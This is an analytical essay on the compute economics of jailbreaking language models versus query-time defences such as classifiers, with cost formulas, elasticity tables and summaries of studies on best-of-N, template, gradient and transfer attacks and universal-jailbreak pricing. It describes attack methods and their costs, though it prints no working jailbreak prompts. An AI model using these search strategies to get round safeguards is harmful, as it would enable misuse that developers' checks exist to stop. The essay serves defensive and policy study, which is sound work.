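# Who pays more compute, the jailbreaker or the defender, and does it matter

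## Jailbreaks and the defences that compute at query time

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to refuse requests for working malware or for instructions on making a nerve agent, and jailbreaks get round that training. Developers have responded in part with query-time defences, safeguards that do extra computation when a query arrives, unlike those built in by training. Developers pay for this computation on all their traffic, nearly all of which comes from people who want nothing harmful.

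### Why safety training has not been enough

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on example conversations, then rewarding it for the answers that human raters prefer. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) points to two weaknesses in this training, both from an earlier paper, *Jailbroken*. First, training rewards the model both for refusing harmful requests and for following instructions, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. Second, safety training generalises less widely than the model's abilities do, so the model may well understand and answer a harmful request in an encoding or a language that hardly appeared in its safety training.

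Screening at query time can stop many jailbreaks that safety training alone does not. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement by Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. 86% of them worked against a version of Claude with only its safety training, and 4.4% worked when additional models screened the prompts and answers. Anthropic had included many of the most effective attacks then known, so 86% is not the rate at which an ordinary user's attempt would succeed, and the drop between the two figures is more informative than either one.

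Greater capability seems to do little by itself to protect models from jailbreaks. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Developers' effort seems to matter much more. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a working jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, though the institute still broke every system it tested. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, attributes the gains to targeted investment. His *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) mentions both separate classifiers and additional training for robustness, so query-time defences cannot be the only cause.

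### Universal jailbreaks

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can find one and reuse it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, explains the worry by imagining a non-expert trying to carry out a dangerous scientific process. This person cannot check the model's answers, so the answers need to be reliable. The process has many steps, so a single lucky answer is of little use, and each step requires specific detail beyond general knowledge. A universal jailbreak meets all of these needs by, in effect, removing the model's safeguards.

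Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one domain. Sharma and colleagues offered bounties for a jailbreak that would answer all ten of their forbidden questions, and counted an answer only if it had at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. By the FAR.AI measure, Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak in July 2026 cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, so the result for those last two models covers only cheap attacks fixed in advance.

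The difference between a narrow jailbreak and a universal one had commercial consequences in June 2026. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter, argued that the technique was narrow and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic afterwards published a draft scale that rates a jailbreak's severity on four axes: its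 breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Its safeguards are therefore meant to keep jailbreaks narrow where possible and to make universal ones "very expensive to produce".

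### One query through a defended service

When a prompt arrives, the service cuts it into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model works on. The model runs a forward pass over them, which means that the data go once through all its layers, and then it generates the answer one token at a time, with a further pass for each. Engineers count this work in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2 × parameters × tokens of them, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. (Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

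Take a model with 100 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500. Suppose the developer adds a checker model, a separate classifier that judges prompts or answers, and that this one has 8 billion parameters. These sizes are invented, but they show where the compute goes:

| Stage | What runs | Approximate FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Conversion to tokens | Negligible |
| Input check | Checker, over 1,000 prompt tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
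| Generation | Main model, over all 1,500 tokens | 30 × 10¹³ |
| Output check | Checker, over 500 answer tokens | 0.8 × 10¹³ |
| Answer | Delivery to the user | Negligible |

The two checks together take 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, against 30 × 10¹³ for the main model. Their overhead, meaning a defence's extra compute as a percentage of the compute used to serve the undefended model, is therefore 8%. Sharma and colleagues reported an overhead of 23.7% for a real system. FLOPs track money only loosely, because chips can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but have to generate an answer's tokens in sequence, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

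The output check usually runs while the model is still writing, so that users can read the answer as it appears. In Sharma and colleagues' design, the checker estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. This cutoff must be implemented correctly as well. One participant in their bounty programme seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, until the team discovered that an implementation error was letting through up to 128 tokens after the checker had flagged the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the separate input and output checkers with a single one. It assesses the prompt first, then the answer in batches together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the question.

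In principle, blocking a request at the input check saves the compute needed to generate an answer. Fable 5 saves only some of that compute, because the service tells the user about the block and sends the request to another model, Opus 4.8, which generates its own answer. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and runs further monitoring offline after the exchange ends.

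### Three ways to spend compute on a query

A developer can run several copies of a prompt, each with small random changes, and take a vote among the results. The hope is that a jailbreak depends on its exact wording and fails when that wording changes, while an ordinary question still works. Mia and colleagues note that every copy needs its own forward passes, so ten copies with full answers use about ten times as much compute as the undefended service.

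A developer can also let the model reason for longer before it answers. Timm and colleagues expect higher reasoning settings to make most models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chance to detect that a prompt is adversarial and a monitor has more reasoning to inspect. In the example above, 1,500 extra tokens of reasoning would double the compute.

Checker models leave the main model unchanged and assess its inputs and outputs. Some are language models themselves, like the one in the example. Others are very small classifiers, called probes, that use activations the main model already computes and add almost no compute.

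When a developer builds defences in by training, it pays up front for the data, the human raters and the training run. After that, a refusal costs no more to serve than any other answer, however many queries the model handles. Mia and colleagues write that retraining is expensive, can damage the model's general abilities or make it refuse too much, and may fail on jailbreaks unlike those the developer had in mind. Retraining a large model is also a slow way to respond to a new attack. A checker needs training too, but it is smaller and the developer can replace it separately. Between 12 and 30 June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.

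### Successful attacks and false refusals

Defences are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of either harmful requests or individual attempts for which an attack works. The choice between the two can make the same defence look much stronger or weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of working, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, which makes p about 6.7%. The defence would then stop about 93% of attempts but fail on half of the requests. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failed attempts and change their approach, so the true success rate for a first attempt could be lower than 6.7%.

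A defence can achieve a low attack success rate by blocking everything, so that rate means little without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless queries the defence blocks. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real Claude traffic. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish statistically from no change. But if the increase held, a service with ten million conversations a day would refuse 38,000 more of them, mostly from people who had done nothing wrong.

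Developers can make a checker miss fewer jailbreaks by lowering the threshold at which it blocks, but it will then block more harmless requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. The classifier it added in June blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Compute overhead doesn't include the effect of these wrongly blocked requests, but it also costs the developer money when a customer gives up on the product.

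### Attackers who hold the weights and attackers who do not

Query-time defences work only where the developer runs the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned parameters, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware and has no reason to run the checkers. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals a model learned in training, and that the developer cannot patch copies it does not host. Davies reports much less progress in defending open-weight models than closed ones.

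Attackers on a hosted service have to send their attempts through the developer's system, where each one costs something and leaves a record. They learn little from each attempt because they see only an answer or a block. A block shows that some safeguard fired, but not necessarily which one or why. A non-expert who gets an answer may have no way to tell whether it is correct without trying it. When Anthropic opened a guarded model to public attack in February 2025, it gave participants an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, and it acknowledged that this made their task easier than a real attacker's.

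On a hosted service, the developer pays to run its defences on every query, while the attacker pays only for its own queries. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it until someone notices. When does extra compute on every query raise the attacker's costs faster than the developer's?

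## The two bills and when their ratio matters

To compare the two sides' costs, it helps to write each as a formula. Over some period, such as a day, a query-time defence costs the developer

D = F + h·c·(B + A)

F is the fixed cost, such as training a checker, h is the overhead as a fraction, and c is the cost of serving one query without the defence. B is the number of harmless queries and A the number of attack queries. The attacker pays

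K = R + n·k

where R is the cost of developing the attack, n the number of attempts and k the cost of each attempt.

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the number of attempts an attacker needs, n, averages 1/p. With p at 1%, that average is 100, but about 37% of attackers would still have no success after 100 attempts, and one in twenty would need about 300 or more. The attempts also have to differ. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that a defence that stops a technique once will typically stop every repeat of it.

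Published prices often leave out R. For instance, Timm and colleagues' estimates of $58 and $278 assume an attacker who already has their tools. An attacker can also do part of the search where the developer cannot see it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimised attack text on an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, then tried it on an 8-billion-parameter model that stood in for a closed one. The text worked on 15% of harmful requests within ten steps, and the rate stayed well below half with more searching. A query-time defence might lower that 15%, but it cannot increase the compute needed to search on the small model.

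### Why the totals settle little

Suppose a service handles 100 million queries a day at $0.01 each, for a total of $1 million a day. Leaving fixed costs aside, the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported would add $237,000 a day. An overhead of 1%, which is closer to that of newer checkers, would add $10,000 a day. For the attacker, a successful search for a jailbreak may be a one-time cost of a few hundred dollars.

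If the search costs $300, the developer spends 790 times as much in a day at the higher overhead and 33 times as much at the lower one. This ratio mostly reflects how popular the service is. If the number of harmless users doubled, D would roughly double and K would stay the same, but the model would be no easier to break. The attacker's own queries hardly affect D, since 10,000 of them add only $23.70 at the higher overhead. The totals would matter if the attacker wanted to drain the developer's budget, but an attacker who wants a harmful answer gains nothing from the developer's bill.

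The developer, then, almost always spends more on compute than the attacker. It should instead ask whether K exceeds what success is worth to a given attacker, whether D is smaller than the loss it prevents, and whether K rises by more than 1% when D rises by 1%.

### What a jailbreak is worth to the attacker

Classical computer security measures a system's strength by its work factor, the effort an adversary must spend to break it. Engineers compare this with the effort realistic adversaries can muster, because a system that is breakable in principle may still be safe in practice. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreaks, arguing that a weakness matters in practice only if its value to the attacker justifies the effort of exploiting it. On this view, a developer can protect a model by making attacks harder to carry out as well as by making them fail.

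The attack that succeeds with the least compute sets the work factor, so a defence that raises the compute needed for only some attacks may achieve very little. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute an attack needed, on average, to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Going from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion raised this 20-fold for an attack that uses the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights, but only 2.8-fold for an attack that tries ready-made prompt templates. Against the larger model, the templates needed about 23 trillion FLOPs per request, less than a tenth of what the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses to answer one query. An attacker who has the templates can therefore avoid the 20-fold increase. These were small models without separate checkers, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to the compute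 needed against a commercial service, but the same reasoning applies to one.

Reuse lowers the attacker's cost further. If a universal jailbreak costs K to find and the attacker uses it for u harmful requests, each answer costs K/u plus the price of a query. Suppose a project needs answers to 50 questions, and queries cost a cent each. With a $300 universal jailbreak, the 50 answers cost $300.50. If each question needed its own $300 search, they would cost about $15,000. A developer who limits each jailbreak to one question can therefore make the project about 50 times as expensive without making any single search harder.

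The attacker can also sell or share the jailbreak, so no single person needs to value it at K. To deter the search, K has to exceed the total value of the answers that all its users might get before the developer blocks the jailbreak.

### What the defence is worth to the developer

The standard model of how much a firm should spend on protecting information comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) the probability after it spends z. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The net benefit of the spending is

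[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, so the firm reaches this point well before removing all the risk.

They then worked out the optimum for two families of functions:

- S = v/(αz + 1)^β
- S = v^(αz + 1)

where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing extra. It is often much less. Take the first family with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000. If an attack is certain to succeed without extra spending, the firm should spend $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss. If the attack has a 50% chance, the firm should spend about $41,000.

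The bound gives a rough check on the overhead for the 100-million-query service. A 23.7% overhead costs $86.5 million a year. That could be optimal only if the developer would otherwise expect to lose more than $235 million a year, for example through a 1% annual chance of losing $23.5 billion. For a 1% overhead, the expected loss would have to exceed about $10 million a year.

The second family also implies that a firm should sometimes spend nothing on its most vulnerable information. With the same α and L, spending is worthwhile only when v lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb's example is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. The news can leak from so many places that guarding one hardly helps. Harmful help from AI models may be similar. Timm and colleagues note that an attacker refused by one model can look for another that complies. One developer's spending then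 prevents less harm than its blocking figures suggest, unless its model can give help that the others cannot.

For jailbreaks that could contribute to mass casualties, though, the 37% bound is a poor upper limit on spending. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about average losses, and they say the model is not meant for catastrophic losses or for protecting national or public assets. A firm that gives extra weight to ruinous losses should spend more. The model also includes only the firm's own loss, and the victims of a chemical attack would mostly have no connection to the developer, so a developer could follow the model correctly and still spend far too little from society's point of view.

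Two other assumptions fit badly. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed, but attackers choose their targets partly by how well defended they are. In later models where the attacker responds to the defence, optimal spending can be substantially higher. Gordon and Loeb also leave out incremental fixed costs. Adding a fixed cost F raises optimal total spending as a share of the expected loss by F/vL, as long as the defence is still worth having. D should still be smaller than the loss it prevents, but for a catastrophe that comparison depends mostly on guesses about a small probability and an enormous loss.

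### How fast attack costs rise with defence

The elasticity of attack cost is the percentage rise in K for each 1% rise in D. If the elasticity is a constant ε, K grows in proportion to D^ε. To multiply K by a factor f, the developer must multiply D by f^(1/ε).

Suppose the developer in the example spends $10,000 a day, a search costs $300, and the developer wants it to cost $300,000:

| Elasticity (ε) | D must grow by a factor of | New daily bill |
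|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 | 1,000 | $10 million |
| 2 | 32 | $316,000 |
| 3 | 10 | $100,000 |

Serving the model costs $1 million a day, so at an elasticity of 1 the defence would cost ten times as much as the service it protects. At an elasticity of 3, it would cost a tenth as much as the service. Real defences won't keep the same elasticity over such a wide range, but the table shows why elasticity matters more than the starting ratio of the bills. Encryption is so successful because its elasticity is very high. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but adds very little to the computation needed to encrypt a message.

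Layers of query-time defence could have a similar effect. Lohn models this for cyberattacks in general. Suppose a service has m layers of defence, and each attempt has an independent chance q of getting past any one of them. An attempt gets past all of them with probability q^m, so the attacker needs 1/q^m attempts on average. If q is 10%, going from one layer to three raises that average from 10 attempts to 1,000. This triples the compute the developer uses to run the defences and multiplies the attacker's compute by 100. If R and F are small, the elasticity is m·ln(1/q), which is 2.3 with one layer and 6.9 with three.

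Even weak layers are effective under these assumptions. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time, but with ten layers the chance that any of five attacks gets through is only 0.1%. By the same formula, 25 layers would give the same protection against a million attacks.

The result changes if attackers learn. Lohn considers an attacker who can always get past a layer after working out how. This attacker has to break each layer only once and fails m(1 − q)/q times on average, or 9 times for one layer and 27 for three. Attack costs rise only in proportion to the number of layers, so the elasticity is 1. It falls below 1 if R is large and the defender's fixed costs are small, because extra layers don't raise R.

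A developer therefore has good reason to hide which layer blocked a request, since an attacker who can't tell has to defeat all the layers at once. The layers also need to fail on different attacks. Two checkers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same jailbreaks, in which case the second raises D but has little effect on K.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured an elasticity directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, though for adversarial training, a defence in which the developer attacks the model and then trains it on the attacks that worked. Most of their tests used models trained to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. For each amount of training compute, they estimated how much compute an attacker needed to change the model's answer on 2% of the examples it had got right. In the spam task the elasticity was below 1 at every model size they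 tested, so when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own.

At a given level of defence compute, larger models took somewhat more compute to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same data to estimate how much adversarial training it takes to bring attack success down to 10% and keep it there, without losing more than two points of accuracy. Larger models needed less defence compute relative to their original training compute, though a smaller share of a much larger training run can still be more compute. When the adversarial training used a weaker attack that tries random text, no model of any size met the target.

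These experiments are weak evidence about query-time defences because adversarial training adds to F, whereas an extra checker or a longer chain of reasoning raises h. The attackers in the spam task could also optimise against each example separately, with far more feedback than a hosted chatbot gives. But the experiments do show that developers can't assume an elasticity above 1.

### Attackers who need a profit and attackers who do not

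Security economists have a good explanation for why most technically possible attacks never happen. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) starts from the condition that a criminal who wants money must expect to gain more than the attack costs. That cost includes finding suitable victims, breaking in, and turning access into money. A stolen bank password, for example, is worth little without someone to move the money, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud.

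Finding victims can be the harder part. Suppose one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and a criminal needs to succeed once in every 20 attacks to break even. The criminal then needs a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Without one, the wasted attacks use up the gains from the successful ones.

Criminals don't have to choose their victims if the attack is scalable, which Herley defines as having a total cost that grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) explains that once the infrastructure is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million. Attacks that take effort for each victim don't scale. According to Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, they are profitable only when a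 few victims are worth far more than the average and the attacker can see which ones.

Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that a method used to attack millions of people has to be profitable on average, because the attacker pays for every attempt, including those that fail. An attacker with a single target needs only that person's weakest point. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

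A universal jailbreak is similarly scalable, but the attacker spreads the cost over harmful requests instead of victims. In the earlier example, the attacker must make 30,000 requests before the query fees equal the $300 cost of the search. Herley observes that any cost that grows in proportion to the number of targets eventually stops an attack from scaling, which is why charging a small fee per email once looked like a promising answer to spam. Forcing the attacker to run a new search for each harmful request would stop jailbreaks from scaling in the same way.

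Profit-seeking criminals may be quite sensitive to such costs, because many of them earn less than people imagine. Herley cites an estimate that a botnet sending a third of the world's spam in 2010 made its owners $2.7 million. But that estimate is old, and if a jailbroken model can research a victim and write a convincing message for a few cents, some attacks that once needed human effort for each victim could become scalable.

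These arguments offer little reassurance about an attacker who wants one catastrophic success. Such an attacker doesn't need to find profitable victims or turn access into money. Herley limits the argument to financially motivated attackers, and notes that cost no longer constrains an attack if the gain is unlimited. The defender then has to block everything, as in the traditional view of security. The ratio of attackers to targets is also less favourable to the defender. Herley reasons that there are far too few determined attackers for each of two billion internet users to face one. But only a few companies make the most capable models, and every determined attacker can try all of them.

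Money, time and skill still limit this attacker. The work factor remains useful because it doesn't depend on a profit motive. K has to exceed the attacker's budget, however much they value success. Other parts of the plan will stop some people, because an attacker with a correct answer about a chemical weapon still has to obtain materials and work with them without getting caught or killed. But those steps also cost money, which makes the jailbreak a small part of the total expense. Someone prepared to spend $100,000 on a plot won't give up because a jailbreak now costs $3,000 instead of $300.

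To push the price beyond that person's whole budget, the developer would have to raise K about 333-fold. Its spending would have to rise from $10,000 a day to about $69,000 at an elasticity of 3, or to $3.3 million at an elasticity of 1, which is more than three times the cost of running the service. A smaller increase in K would still stop attackers with smaller budgets, who are probably more numerous.

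## What it costs to find a jailbreak

An attacker's cost, K in the earlier formula, depends on how many attempts a success takes and what each attempt costs. The simplest search repeats a request in slightly different forms until the model gives a harmful answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured the cost of this search using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Hughes and colleagues altered the text of each request at random and sent each model up to 10,000 versions of it, stopping at the first success. The attacker needs very little skill and no access to the model's weights, but must be able to tell a harmful answer from a refusal. Hughes and colleagues used a second model for this and checked by hand the answers it judged harmful.

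| Model | Attempts allowed per request | Share of requests that succeeded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 54% | $1.61 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 66% | $43.30 |
| GPT-4o | 10,000 | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 250 | 50% | $40.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10,000 | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10,000 | 50% | $3,428 |

The costs include running the judge, which made up 95% of the total for the cheapest models. Hughes and colleagues don't specify whether each figure covers one request or all 159. If the $1.61 for GPT-4o-mini covers the whole set, each of the roughly 87 successes cost about two cents. Even if it covers only one request, the price would deter almost nobody.

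These prices are out of date because the models are from 2024. Hughes and colleagues also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter and counted an answer as a success if it gave any relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete.

The prompts this attack finds are also much less useful than a universal jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful text prompt again, it worked only about 30% of the time on average. Each prompt also contains only one request, so the attacker has to run a new search for every question. Combining the random changes with an existing general-purpose jailbreak made the search much shorter. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 218 attempts matched the earlier result from 6,000, although each attempt used a much longer prompt.

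### Why more attempts bring diminishing returns

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts per request succeeded on 41% of requests, 1,000 on 63% and 10,000 on 78%. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted this pattern well:

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, which here means the share of requests for which the attack succeeds. N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants that depend on the model. For the three Sonnet figures, the left-hand side is 0.89, 0.47 and 0.25, falling by nearly half each time N grows tenfold. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

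A single request doesn't behave like this. If every attempt has the same chance p, the chance of having no success after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. The slower growth comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of requests, with p at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

| Attempts per request | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Whole benchmark |
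|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Success in each group rises quickly once N approaches 1/p, the average number of attempts needed, but the attacker has to make ten times as many attempts to get through one more group. Real requests seem to vary similarly. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, the number of attempts before the first success was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. An exact power law requires the share of requests with a success chance below x to shrink as a power of x.

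The hardest questions therefore take up most of the attacker's attempts. Someone who needs one answer from each group in the invented benchmark would make 11,110 attempts on average, 10,000 of them on a single question. An attacker with a long project can't rely on the average success rate if the project fails without its hardest step.

### Does the power law hold?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the share of harmful prompts with no successful jailbreak falls faster than a power law as attempts increase. Biroli tested 400 harmful prompts on two small open models, with 10,000 random alterations of each prompt. Under a power law, the exponent describing how quickly that share falls would stay constant. It rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. At an exponent of 2, ten times as many attempts leave only a hundredth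 as many prompts without a success.

Biroli's explanation is that the success chances follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Very hard prompts are then rarer than a power law requires. Biroli fitted a five-parameter model of this kind to results from up to 100 alterations and used it to predict the share of failures at much larger numbers of alterations. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for a competing model that produces an exact power law.

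Halder and colleagues reported in another 2026 paper that the power law changes to exponential growth when N is large. Biroli thinks this happens because the benchmarks are small. Once every prompt but the hardest has succeeded, the curve follows that prompt's exponential. In larger random subsets of the 400 prompts, the change came at a larger N, which supports this explanation.

The dispute affects how far a developer can trust a short test. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a short test will overestimate how long a model keeps refusing the hardest requests. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts erred in this direction, consistently underestimating the final success rate on the models that proved easiest to attack.

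But Biroli's models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters and no separate checkers. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. A customer of a hosted service can't do that, though a test with altered text gave similar results. The main automated judge was poor. When it flagged an answer as harmful, people in a blind check agreed only 14% of the time. The pattern still held under a stricter judge, which people agreed with 79% of the time.

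Both accounts assume that each attempt is a new draw. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a hundred retries in one of their own tests amounted to a single attempt, because neither the prompt nor the model's settings allowed any real variation. Even when a model's answers vary randomly, identical retries succeed less often than varied ones. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 24% of requests with 500 varied attempts, 3.5 times the rate with 500 identical ones. An attacker who treats identical retries as varied attempts will therefore underestimate the compute needed.

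### Counting the attacker's compute

Attempts also differ greatly in how much computation they take. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the FLOPs for everything the attacker runs. At each step, this includes forward passes through the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the judge that assesses the answer. For attacks that use gradients, they also count backward passes, which take about twice as many FLOPs as forward passes.

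The study compared three attacks. The template attack puts the request into a ready-made prompt, so each step needs only one answer from the target and one verdict on that answer. The iterative attack adds a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites the prompt based on the last answer. The gradient attack tests 128 small changes to the prompt at every step, which takes the equivalent of about 131 forward passes before the target writes its answer.

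For each attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average FLOPs spent per request. The "compute to 50% risk" is the average FLOPs at which that share reaches half. If the share never reaches half within the attack's ten steps, they record this number as infinite.

They applied this to Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that is available at each stage of its training. The figures are in TFLOPs, or trillions of FLOPs:

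| Tulu 3 8B after | Gradient attack | Iterative attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Training on human preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning (final model) | 504 | 72 | 26 |

None of these is a large amount of compute. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 300 TFLOPs to answer one ordinary query, so even the gradient attack on the final Tulu model uses less compute than two such queries. It still uses about 20 times as much as the template attack.

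Training a model further can reduce the compute needed to jailbreak it. The last two stages of training halved the compute used by the least demanding attack, from 52 TFLOPs to 26, while its success rate within ten steps rose from 50% to 90% of requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers can weaken its tendency to refuse.

Safety training had mixed effects on a small Qwen model. It slightly raised the compute needed for the template attack, from 21 to 25 TFLOPs. But the gradient attack, which had never reached a 50% success rate on the original model, reached it on the safety-trained version with 189 TFLOPs. The compute needed to attack the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment at the high end and cybercrime at the low end. An average over all requests would therefore make the model look harder to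 misuse for cybercrime than it is.

Between the Qwen models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed for the gradient attack rose 20-fold, from 20 to 400 TFLOPs, and the compute needed for the templates rose 2.8-fold, from 8 to 23 TFLOPs. Much of the 20-fold rise occurs because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes 14 times as much compute for both the attacker and the developer. If size counted as a defence and the developer's compute rose 14-fold, the elasticity of attack compute would be about 1.1 for the gradient attack and 0.4 for the templates.

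The second of those figures is probably too low for a real attacker. The judge in these experiments had 8 billion parameters regardless of the target's size. A 250-token answer from the smallest Qwen model takes only 0.25 TFLOPs, so most of the 8 TFLOPs must have gone to the judge. An attacker who can assess the answers without a judge model would start from a much lower amount of compute, but that amount would grow more steeply with the target's size.

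### Searching on one model to attack another

An attacker can't run a gradient search on a closed model, so they have to run it on an open one and hope the result transfers, as it did for 15% of requests in the test described earlier. The search took little compute because the open model in that test was small. A gradient attack reached 50% success on that model with 20 TFLOPs, compared with about 500 TFLOPs when it attacked Tulu, which has 8 billion parameters, directly.

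Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the limit on transfer to the quality of the text and the target's resistance, which more searching doesn't change. An attacker with 50 questions could expect answers to seven or eight. That would be enough for someone who wanted any harmful answer at all, but someone who needed all 50 would have to find another method for the rest.

General techniques may transfer better than exact prompts. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked widely shared jailbreak prompts, so they took the ideas behind published attacks and wrote new versions. Some of the techniques raised success rates on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain they tested, while the effect of others depended on the model or the subject. An attacker who understands why a jailbreak works can reuse that knowledge after a developer has blocked the original prompt.

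### The price of a universal jailbreak

It is hard to measure an attack on a commercial service in FLOPs, because the attacker pays by the token and usually doesn't know how large the model is. FAR.AI's leaderboard instead gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced attacker on their team had chosen.

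Each combination was first tested on eight requests in each domain. Those that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on the full set of 72.

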